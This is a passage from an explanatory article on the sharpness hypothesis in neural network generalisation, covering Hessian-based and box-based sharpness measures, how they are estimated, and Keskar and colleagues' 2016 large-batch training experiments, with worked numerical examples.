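# Sharpness and generalisation in deep networks: large-batch training and the large comparisons of generalisation measures

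## Background: training, minima and the sharpness hypothesis

The sharpness of a trained neural network is how much its training loss rises when its weights change slightly. According to the sharpness hypothesis, which dates from the 1990s, sharp networks do worse on new data than flat ones, whose loss barely changes. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why training with large batches of data can reduce accuracy. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, included sharpness in a comparison of more than 40 quantities that might predict how well a network handles new data. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that researchers still disagree about whether flatness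 is associated with good performance.

### Training a network

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image, using adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights. It outputs a probability for each possible class, and training searches for weights that give the right class a high probability on a set of labelled examples, the training set.

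The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For classification it is usually cross-entropy: take minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and average over the training set. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. With M training examples, and fᵢ(w) for the loss on example i when the weights are w, the training loss is

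f(w) = (1/M) · Σ fᵢ(w).

Training starts from random weights and lowers this number in many small steps. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over every example at every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random handful of examples, the batch:

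new w = old w − α · (average of ∇fᵢ(w) over the examples in the batch).

The factor α is the learning rate, or step size. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and Keskar and colleagues give its usual range as 32 to 512. Many practitioners use variants of SGD such as Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each weight.

Batch size affects training in two ways. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, with a typical error that shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. Batch size also determines the number of updates per epoch, which is one pass through the training data. With 50,000 training images, batches of 250 give 200 updates per epoch and batches of 5,000 give 10. Raising the batch size and changing nothing else therefore reduces both the noise and the number of updates.

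Large batches can speed up training by keeping more processors busy, since the examples in a batch can be processed in parallel. But practitioners had noticed well before 2016 that networks trained with large batches often had lower test accuracy (the large-batch gap).

### Many minima fit the same data

Training stops when the loss no longer falls. The weights are then at a minimum, or in practice somewhere near one. What matters to the user is the error on new examples from the same source, which researchers estimate with a test set that they keep out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data: a network with no training errors and 8% test error has a gap of 8 percentage points. (Keskar and colleagues use the phrase "generalization gap" for the large-batch gap, which is a difference between two networks' test accuracies and not between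 one network's test and training errors.)

Zero training error guarantees very little about the generalisation gap. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in an image dataset with random ones and trained standard networks on it with the same training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, such a network can do no better than guess on new images, so its test error is about 90%. With the correct labels, the same kind of network also reaches zero training error, but its test error is low. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if networks generalised because they could represent only simple rules, as the classical explanation holds, they should have failed to fit the random labels.

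Even with correct labels, networks that fit the training data perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 with plain SGD from two starting points, in each case until it made no training errors. From a random start, it reached 84.8% test accuracy. From the weights of a network that had first memorised random labels for altered copies of the same images, it reached only 56.0% and moved far less from its starting weights. Plain SGD can therefore reach bad minima, though ordinary practice mostly avoids them. When Liu and colleagues added two standard aids, a penalty on large weights and random alterations of the training images, test accuracy was 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the other.

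Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. Such a network usually has many minima with equally low loss, and different training algorithms may reach different ones, as *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains. The number of weights alone does not determine how well a model generalises. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) compared a network of about 270,000 weights with a linear model of about 298,000. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training data perfectly, but the network scored 92% on the test set and the linear model scored 49%.

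Something other than the training loss must distinguish good minima from bad ones, and Huang and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss around them. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers and deliberately produced a bad minimum by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra images. This network and one trained without the term both classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 28.2% with the term and 97.1% without it. The loss also rose much more steeply around the bad minimum. This is an extreme case, because networks are not normally trained to give wrong answers, but it shows the kind of pattern that the sharpness hypothesis predicts.

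### Why a steep minimum might cost accuracy

The usual explanation needs only one weight. Suppose that near its minimum w∗ the training loss is

½h(w − w∗)².

The number h is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. A large h means a narrow valley and a small h a wide one. Now suppose that the test loss is the same curve moved sideways by a distance d, because the test examples are a slightly different sample. Training ends at w∗, where the training loss is zero, but the test loss there is ½hd². With a shift of d = 0.1, the cost is

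- ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 when h = 1
- ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 when h = 100.

The two minima look identical on the training data and differ a hundredfold on the test data.

With many weights, curvature depends on direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature in its principal directions. *ZENITH* (2026) derives the corresponding result that a shift of length d raises the loss by at most ½λd², where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The increase reaches that limit only if the shift is along the direction of greatest curvature.

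The sideways shift between training and test loss is an assumption. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, note that earlier work commonly relied on it without stating it formally, and they tested it. They plotted the training and test loss of a network trained on CIFAR-10 along a line through the trained weights, matched the heights of the two curves' lowest points, and slid one curve sideways. At a shift of 0.4 the curves overlapped almost perfectly, and the largest mismatch fell from 0.223 to 0.0335. Other lines, networks and datasets gave similar results. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, also found that the training loss and test error surfaces were similar in shape but not aligned.

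The assumption seems reasonable as a local description, at least along some lines. But He and colleagues had to remove a difference in height before the curves would match, and curvature doesn't explain that part of the gap. They also found that the loss often climbs steeply on one side of a minimum and gently on the other, so the direction of the shift matters as well as the curvature. The worked example also assumes the same d for both minima. If the shift at the sharp minimum were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss there would rise by ½ × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.005, the same as at the flat one. The picture makes the hypothesis plausible, but it can't establish that real sharp minima generalise worse.

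### The original argument: fewer digits

The usual citation for the hypothesis is "Flat Minima", a 1997 article by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They had already set out the argument in a shorter conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. The argument concerns how much information it takes to specify a network and does not involve shifted curves.

If the loss in the two valleys is allowed to rise by 0.005, the weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction when h = 1, but by only 0.01 when h = 100. If the first minimum is at 0.70, any value from 0.6 to 0.8 is acceptable, so "0.7" is precise enough. If the second is at 0.73, only values from 0.72 to 0.74 are acceptable, so the description needs a second decimal place. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore adds one digit to the weight's description.

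Hochreiter and Schmidhuber formalised flatness by fixing a tolerable error and drawing a box around each acceptable setting of the weights, within which the error stays tolerable. If Δw is half the width of the box along one weight, describing that weight takes about −log Δw bits, and describing the whole network takes the sum over all its weights. A flat minimum has a large box, so it takes fewer bits to describe.

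The minimum description length principle links short descriptions to performance on new data. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) had applied it to neural networks. According to this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. A more complicated model can always reduce the bits needed to describe its errors, but the model itself takes more bits to describe. Between two networks that fit the training data equally well, the principle favours the one with fewer bits in its weights, which is the flatter one.

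Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's strict condition for flatness requires the permitted change in each weight to affect the output about equally, because this gives the shortest expected description for a box of given volume in weight space. They also assumed that minima on the training set lie close to good settings for the full problem, and that the full problem does not require every weight to be exact. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues (2017) judged the assumptions and approximations in the 1997 version of the argument strong enough to cast doubt on its applicability.

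Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the idea by training networks to minimise the error plus a multiple of the description length. In one experiment, with 200 noisy training points and a best achievable error rate of 9.27%, ten ordinary networks had error rates between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that optimum. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it. The networks were tiny by later standards, and the method also pruned unneeded units, so the result supports the whole procedure more than it supports flatness alone.

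### Four claims

People who discuss the sharpness hypothesis often run several statements together. At least four are worth separating:

1. Large batches lead to sharper minima.
2. Among networks that fit the training data, sharper ones generalise worse.
3. Sharpness is the cause of the accuracy lost with large batches.
4. A sharpness measure can rank networks trained in many different ways by how well they generalise.

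Claim 1 is only about training, so an experimenter can test it without test data by training the same network with small and large batches and measuring the sharpness of each solution. It is hard to decide what to hold fixed, because with the same number of epochs the large-batch run makes fewer updates.

Testing claim 2 requires measuring the sharpness and test error of a collection of networks with similar training loss. The result can depend on which networks are compared. Huang and colleagues compared normal minima with ones deliberately made to generalise badly, and found the bad ones sharper. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks trained on a small part of a dataset with networks trained on more of it, and measured the loss around all of them on the small part only. On this measure, the networks trained on more data were in smaller, sharper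 basins, yet they generalised far better. Claim 2 therefore describes at most a tendency among the minima that training on a given dataset normally finds, not a law about all minima.

Claim 3 is causal, and claims 1 and 2 could both be true even if it is false. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting such as batch size may change both the sharpness and the generalisation gap, while the sharpness itself has no effect on the gap. Perhaps large-batch networks lose accuracy because they receive fewer updates, and their sharpness is a by-product. Distinguishing these explanations requires an intervention, such as changing sharpness at a fixed batch size, or recovering the lost accuracy and checking whether the sharpness also disappears.

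Claim 4 is the most demanding in one respect, because a single scale has to work across networks that differ in depth, width, training algorithm and other ways. It does not require sharpness to cause anything. A recent experiment shows how it can fail where claim 2 appears to hold. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer training algorithm, using 64 runs for each. They measured sharpness with the change to each weight scaled to that weight's size. Among networks trained with the same algorithm at a constant learning rate, sharpness and the generalisation gap were clearly correlated, with coefficients from 0.45 to 0.69. This relation did not hold across algorithms. Muon's networks had less than half the average sharpness of the others, but their generalisation gap was not correspondingly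 smaller. When the learning rate declined during training, which improved accuracy with all three algorithms, Čović and colleagues did not find the predicted correlation.

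## How sharpness is defined and estimated

Different small changes to a network's weights raise the loss by different amounts, so a definition of sharpness has to specify which changes count, how large they can be, and whether to take the largest rise or the average. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes up to a given size. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise under random changes of a given size.

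For small changes at a minimum, the Hessian H determines both. The gradient is zero there, so adding a vector of changes v to the weights w raises the training loss by about

f(w + v) − f(w) ≈ ½ · vᵀHv.

The largest rise in the loss for a weight change of length ρ is then ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. This is the limit given earlier for a shifted loss. If each weight instead receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the average rise is ½σ² · tr(H), where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

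### The largest eigenvalue

For a network with 270,000 weights, the Hessian H has about 73 billion entries, and the time needed to compute its eigenvalues exactly grows with the cube of the number of weights. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source package that avoids writing the matrix out. It needs only the product of H with a vector v. To get this, the package computes the gradient g, multiplies it by v to get the single number gᵀv, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights while holding v fixed. The result is Hv, and computing it takes about as much computation as one gradient.

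Power iteration uses this product to find the largest eigenvalue:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Scale the result to length 1, call it v, and go back to step 2.

Each multiplication stretches the component of v along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so v gradually aligns with the direction of greatest curvature and vᵀHv converges to λ. The speed depends on the relative gap between the two largest eigenvalues. If they are 100 and 50, each multiplication halves the component along the second eigenvector relative to the component along the first. If they are 100 and 99, that halving takes about 69 multiplications. The Lanczos method also uses products with H, but it combines all the vectors computed so far and usually needs fewer products.

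### The trace

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace from random vectors. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute vᵀHv. Written out, this is

vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

In the first sum every vᵢ² is 1, so the sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. In the second sum each product vᵢvⱼ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the terms average to zero. A single draw can be far off, but the average over many draws approaches the trace. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product.

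Yao and colleagues recommend looking beyond the largest eigenvalues, because these may not represent the loss surface in a network with millions of weights. Their package also estimates the distribution of all the eigenvalues. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) had already estimated this distribution for networks with more than 10 million weights, again using only Hessian-vector products.

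### Two minima, two rankings

The choice between worst case and average can reverse a comparison. Suppose a network has 100 weights and two minima with these eigenvalues:

- Minimum A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1.
- Minimum B has 100 eigenvalues of 10.

Within a radius of 0.1, the worst-case rise in loss is ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 at A and ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 at B, so A is ten times as sharp. With noise of σ = 0.1 on every weight, the average rise is ½ × 0.01 × 199 ≈ 1 at A and ½ × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 at B, so by this definition B is about five times as sharp.

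The averages are larger than the worst cases here only because the noise is larger. Noise of σ = 0.1 on each of 100 weights produces a change of length about 0.1 × √100 = 1, ten times the radius. With σ = 0.01, the typical length matches the radius, and the average rises are about 0.01 at A and 0.05 at B. B still has the larger average rise, although A has the larger worst-case rise, because on average only a hundredth of a random change's squared length lies along A's steep direction.

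Both calculations are correct, but we can't tell from geometry alone which is relevant to generalisation. The average matters if the test loss is the training loss shifted in a random direction, but the largest eigenvalue matters more if the shift tends to follow the steep directions. Real minima can be lopsided like A. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply in only a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space.

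### Keskar's box

Keskar and colleagues thought the eigenvalues too expensive to compute for large networks, so they searched for a high loss near the solution directly. Each weight wᵢ may change by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1) in either direction, which defines a box around the trained weights. Their sharpness measure is

100 × (largest loss in the box − f(w)) / (1 + f(w)).

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measures sharpness within a small box around the trained weights, with the box's size set by ε = 0.001 or ε = 0.0005. Sharpness is the largest increase in loss within the box, divided by one plus the loss at the trained weights and multiplied by 100. If the loss is 0.01 at the trained weights and reaches a maximum of 0.515 in the box, the sharpness is 100 × 0.505 / 1.01 = 50. When the training loss is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1 and has little effect.

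The width of the box in each direction depends on the size of the corresponding weight, but when the weights are much smaller than 1, the width is nearly the same in every direction. With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 can change by 0.00105 and a weight of 0.001 can change by 0.001001, so the first weight is 50 times as large as the second but can change by only about 5% more.

A narrow box can still allow a large overall change. In a network with 270,000 weights, moving every weight by 0.001 adds up to a distance of about 0.5. The corners of the box also make it behave differently from a ball of fixed radius. Take the two minima above and a box that lets every weight change by 0.01, so that its corners are at distance 0.1. The worst rise at B is 0.05, as before. The worst rise at A depends on where its steep direction points:

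- If it lies along a single weight, the box allows a move of only 0.01 that way, and the worst rise is about 0.01.
- If it involves all the weights equally, it runs straight into a corner, and the worst rise is 0.5.

A can therefore come out flatter or sharper than B on a box measure, even though its eigenvalues are the same in both cases.

Keskar and colleagues searched the box with 10 iterations of L-BFGS-B, an optimisation method that keeps each variable within fixed limits and uses recent gradients to estimate curvature. They stopped at 10 because every evaluation of the full training loss required a lot of computation.

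They also ran the search in a random 100-dimensional subspace by drawing a random matrix R with 100 columns and considering only changes of the form Ry, where y is a list of 100 numbers. The limit on each yᵢ has the same form as before, with the trained weights converted to the subspace's coordinates. They used this second search to check the first, in case the maximisation was inaccurate or the high loss existed only in a tiny part of the space.

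### The largest change a network can tolerate

Keskar's measure fixes the size of the change and records the rise in loss. Jiang and colleagues did the reverse in their 2019 comparison: they fixed the amount of damage and looked for the largest change that stayed within it. The limit was a training error of 10%. A flat network tolerates a large change, so they took one over the square of the size, which makes a higher number mean a sharper network. There are four versions:

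| Measure | Change to each weight | Condition on training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/σ² | random, with standard deviation σ | average at most 10% |
| 1/α² | any change up to α | worst case at most 10% |
| 1/σ′² | random, with standard deviation σ′ times the weight's size | average at most 10% |
| 1/α′² | any change up to α′ times the weight's size | worst case at most 10% |

The last two are magnitude-aware. If α′ = 0.5, a weight of 0.05 can change by 0.025 and a weight of 0.001 by only 0.0005. Neither can change sign, whereas a fixed change of 0.025 could swamp the smaller one. The formal definitions add a small constant of 0.001, so that the variance of the noise on weight wᵢ is σ′²wᵢ² + 0.001² and the worst-case limit is α′|wᵢ| + 0.001. (Scaling by weight size also helps with an objection to sharpness that involves rescaling, discussed below with the theorems.)

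The Hessian measures also have magnitude-aware versions. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ| and take the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the resulting matrix. They compute these with the same algorithms as for the ordinary Hessian.

If the limit were a rise of r in the loss and the quadratic formula held exactly, the largest tolerable σ would satisfy ½σ² · tr(H) = r, so 1/σ² would equal tr(H)/(2r). This is 199/(2r) at minimum A above and 1,000/(2r) at B, so 1/σ² would rank the two minima in the same order as the trace. However, a change that brings training error to 10% may be far too large for the quadratic formula, in which case 1/σ² also reflects the shape of the loss further from the minimum.

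Jiang and colleagues found σ by binary search, which assumes that more noise does more damage. They report that this holds for almost all of their networks. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for σ, and try the midpoint.
2. Add random noise of that size to the trained weights and measure accuracy on randomly chosen batches of training data. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results.
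3. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 percentage points, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. If it has fallen by less, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the fall is close enough to 10 points or the two limits are nearly equal.

For example, the search might start with limits of 0 and 1. Suppose σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 60 points, so the upper limit becomes 0.5. If σ = 0.25 lowers it by 30 points, the upper limit becomes 0.25. If σ = 0.125 lowers it by only 4 points, the answer lies between 0.125 and 0.25, and the next value to try is 0.1875. Ten rounds shrink the interval by a factor of about 1,000. The procedure uses only the network's outputs under each draw of noise, so it doesn't require gradients.

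The worst-case version has to find a damaging change to the weights at every trial value of α. This takes gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. Training error changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Jiang and colleagues climbed the cross-entropy loss instead and measured accuracy afterwards. The gradient is also very weak at a well-trained solution, so they began each ascent with a small random displacement, which made the search much faster. After each step they pulled the weights back inside the permitted range. They repeated the ascent from several displacements and used the lowest accuracy to decide whether to raise or lower α.

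Searching by gradient ascent takes far more computation than searching with random noise. With 10 trial values, 10 starting displacements and 20 ascent steps, measuring the sharpness of one network takes 2,000 gradient computations, and a comparison may involve thousands of networks.

### What makes the estimates unreliable

A worst-case search can miss the point within the limits where the loss is highest, which makes a network look flatter than it is. The size of this error may vary between networks, because the search may do better on some loss surfaces than on others. Part of the measured difference in sharpness would then come from how hard the maximum is to find. Average-case estimates have random errors that shrink with more samples.

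One way to check whether a search has run long enough is to give it more steps. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used 20 steps of Auto-PGD, a form of gradient ascent that adjusts its own step size. The sharpness of their CIFAR-10 networks barely changed with 50, 100 or 200 steps. This suggests that more steps of the same method would not have helped, though it doesn't prove that the search had found the true maximum. They also searched for a separate worst change to the weights on each batch of training examples and averaged the results. This gives a value at least as high as searching for one change that is bad for all the examples together, so the two results are not directly comparable.

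The size of the change matters as well. Consider two losses that depend on a single weight x, with minima at zero:

- first loss: ½x² + 1,000x⁴
- second loss: 5x².

Which of two minima is sharper can depend on how far from the minimum the loss is measured. Take the losses x²/2 + 1000x⁴ and 5x², which both have their minimum at x = 0. The curvature there is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. At x = 0.01 the losses are 0.00006 and 0.0005, so the second is still sharper. At x = 0.1 they are 0.105 and 0.05, so the first is sharper. The Hessian at the minimum does not reflect this reversal, because the x⁴ term contributes nothing to it.

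Andriushchenko and colleagues found that changing the radius could change the sign of the correlation between sharpness and test error. For one magnitude-aware worst-case measure on ResNet-18 networks, the rank correlation was −0.36 at the smallest radius and 0.26 at a radius eight times as large. Cheng and colleagues compared eigenvalue and trace measures at infinitesimal and larger scales and concluded that the scale usually matters much more than the choice of measure. A result reported at a single radius may therefore not hold at another.

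A very small radius causes a different problem if training stopped short of a minimum. The gradient is then not quite zero, and the worst-case rise is roughly the radius times the length of the gradient. Curvature contributes only in proportion to the radius squared, so for a small enough radius the gradient dominates. The measure then mostly records how far training had got. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by moving the weights the same distance in opposite directions and computing

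[f(w + σv) + f(w − σv) − 2f(w)] / σ².

The gradient's contributions cancel, and what remains approaches the curvature along v as σ shrinks.

Batch normalisation, a common component, adds further complications. It rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, using statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. When it uses the current batch, the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch, so *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* defines the loss for whole batches rather than single examples.

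Batch normalisation also makes the scale of the preceding weights arbitrary. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because the normalisation divides the factor out. But each weight then has to move ten times as far to have the same effect, and the curvature with respect to those weights falls by a factor of 100. Keskar's box does little to correct for this, because a weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.5 can move less than 1.5 times as far within it. Jiang and colleagues removed this source of arbitrariness by merging the normalisation into the neighbouring weights before measuring anything.

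The effect of batch normalisation on sharpness depends on a network's depth. When Yao and colleagues removed it from residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network became flatter and a 32-layer network became sharper, although both became less accurate. In the 20-layer network, the largest eigenvalue fell from about 150 to 100 and test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3%. In the 32-layer network, the trace rose from about 2,000 to 10,000 and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 66.6%.

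The curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as a network grows more confident. With two classes, let z be the score in favour of the correct class and p the probability the network assigns to that class. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p = 0.9, about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 0.001 when p = 0.999.

Doubling the final-layer weights of a network that classifies every training example correctly doubles all its scores. Its predicted classes do not change, so neither does its test error. But a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.988, and the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.012. Scaling the changes by weight size offsets only part of this fall. With the weights doubled, the scaling multiplies the curvature by four, which gives a magnitude-aware curvature of 0.048, about half the original value. It approaches zero as the weights grow further.

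A network that trained for longer can therefore look flatter merely because it is more confident. As one remedy, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested dividing the scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Multiplying the final layer by a constant then has no effect. Another remedy is to compare only networks with the same training loss. The 10% limit used by Jiang and colleagues also helps, since training error depends only on which class has the highest score, not on how confident the network is.

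### Measuring very large networks

Hessian-vector products are difficult to use in large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that eigenvalue methods can need hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge. The fast code that these models use for attention, one of their main operations, also typically lacks the second derivatives that Hessian-vector products require. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) avoids the second problem by using a simpler implementation of attention for the measurement. It also divides the trace by the number of weights so that models of different sizes can be compared.

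Kalra and colleagues propose critical sharpness, a measure that takes less compute and uses the link between curvature and learning rate. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η is greater than 2/h, the weight ends up further from the minimum and the loss rises. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. To find that rate, the method doubles or halves a trial rate until it has an interval containing the answer, then narrows the interval by bisection. The search needs only five or six evaluations of the loss, and the researchers applied it to language models with up to 7 billion weights.

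Critical sharpness measures curvature along the direction of the update, which may not be the steepest one. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest. Near minimum A in the earlier example, an update with no component along the steep direction would give a value of 1, even though the eigenvalue along that direction is 100. Kalra and colleagues saw a milder form of this in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set as one batch. Early in training, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost constant. Critical sharpness jumped to a similar level only later.

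As in the smaller networks, sharpness can also be estimated by measuring how random or deliberate changes to the weights affect the loss, instead of computing the eigenvalue. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses such an estimate for models with billions of weights, where the eigenvalues are infeasible to compute. In Pythia-14m, a language model with about 14 million weights, it finds that the estimate closely follows the true largest eigenvalue throughout pretraining.

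## The 2016 large-batch experiments

Keskar and colleagues, at Northwestern University and Intel, set out to explain the large-batch gap. They considered five possible explanations, which they credit to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks:

- Large-batch training overfits the training data.
- It settles into the minimum nearest its starting weights instead of exploring.
- It reaches a different kind of minimum, which generalises worse.
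- It makes too few updates.
- It stops at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some directions.

They concluded that their data strongly supported two of these, the lack of exploration and the different kind of minimum.

### Six networks and two batch sizes

The experiments used six classifiers. F1 and F2 are fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. F1 was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and F2 on TIMIT, a speech dataset with about 721,000 training examples and 1,973 classes. C1 to C4 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. C1 and C2 were trained on CIFAR-10, and C3 and C4 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes instead of 10. C1 and C3 are modelled on AlexNet, and C2 and C4 on the deeper VGG, both popular designs at the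 time. All six networks use batch normalisation.

Keskar and colleagues trained each network with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, 6,000 for MNIST and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. The large-batch runs therefore made 10 updates per epoch, while the small-batch runs made about 196 on CIFAR-10 and 2,818 on TIMIT.

The small-batch and large-batch runs both used Adam, and each experiment ran five times from different random starting points. Training continued, with no time limit, until the loss stopped improving. Large-batch runs with plain SGD and two other algorithms gave similar results.

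The paper does not give the learning rates. The script that Keskar and colleagues released for some of their plots, *plot_parametric_plot.py*, uses Adam's default settings for both batch sizes and trains for 20 epochs. With batches of 5,000, that is only 200 updates. The next section discusses whether the large-batch gap persists when the learning rate and number of updates suit the batch size. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later researchers found ways to remove the gap.

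The table gives the average results. Sharpness is the box measure described earlier, with ε = 0.001.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
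| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

All six networks had higher test accuracy when trained with small batches. The difference was between 2.0 and 5.3 percentage points on five of them. On F1 it was only 0.22 points, or about 22 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images with large-batch training.

In most cases the large-batch networks fitted the training data just as well. Training accuracy was above 99% for both batch sizes on every network except F2, where it averaged 99.99% with small batches and 98.35% with large ones. F2's large-batch training accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, so some of its large-batch gap may come from runs that never fitted the training data properly. Poor fitting can't explain the gaps on F1, C3 and C4, where the large-batch runs had slightly higher training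 accuracy.

Keskar and colleagues also argued that large-batch training did not generalise worse because of overfitting in the usual sense, where test accuracy peaks and then declines as the network learns the peculiarities of its training set. They plotted accuracy during training for F2 and C1 and saw no such decline, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

### How sharp the large-batch solutions were

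With a training loss close to zero, a sharpness of 707 means that somewhere in the box the loss is about 7.07 higher than at the trained weights. A loss that high corresponds to a typical probability of less than 0.1% for the correct class, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. So changing each of the large-batch C1's weights by little more than 0.001 can turn a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly into one that does far worse than guessing. For the small-batch C1, the worst change the search found raised the loss by only 0.286, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 75%.

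Across the six networks, the large-batch solutions were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. They were also sharper when sharpness was measured over a box half as wide. If the loss were exactly quadratic, halving the width would divide the sharpness by four. For the large-batch solutions, the sharpness fell by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, so curvature at the minimum is only a rough guide to these values.

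The search in 100 random dimensions gave lower values but the same pattern, with large-batch solutions 12 to 84 times as sharp as small-batch ones. For C2 trained with large batches, sharpness fell from 925 in the full space to 25 in the random subspace, which suggests that the most damaging changes lie in directions that a random choice mostly misses. For C3 it fell only slightly, from 259 to 236.

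The loss around the large-batch solutions was steep in only about 5% of the dimensions. But F1 has about 1.5 million weights, so that is still more than 70,000 dimensions.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed all the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks and found them similarly lopsided, with most close to zero and a few much larger. When they trained networks on artificial data with 2 to 50 classes, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Training with large batches did not change this number but made the large eigenvalues larger.

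This is useful support for claim 1, that large batches lead to sharper minima, because it does not depend on Keskar's box or on a search that stops after 10 iterations. A small recent study also supports the claim. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured a largest eigenvalue of 0.19 after small-batch training and 2.24 after large-batch training, with test accuracies of 85.78% and 84.17%.

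In all six networks the large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate than the small-batch one, but the size of the sharpness difference was a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. C2 had the sharpest large-batch solution of the six, but its large-batch gap was the second smallest. C4's solution was less than half as sharp as C2's, and its gap was the largest. F1's large-batch solution was about 170 times as sharp as its small-batch one, yet it lost almost no accuracy. These networks learned different tasks, so this isn't a fair test of whether sharpness can rank networks (claim 4).

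### The loss along a line between two solutions

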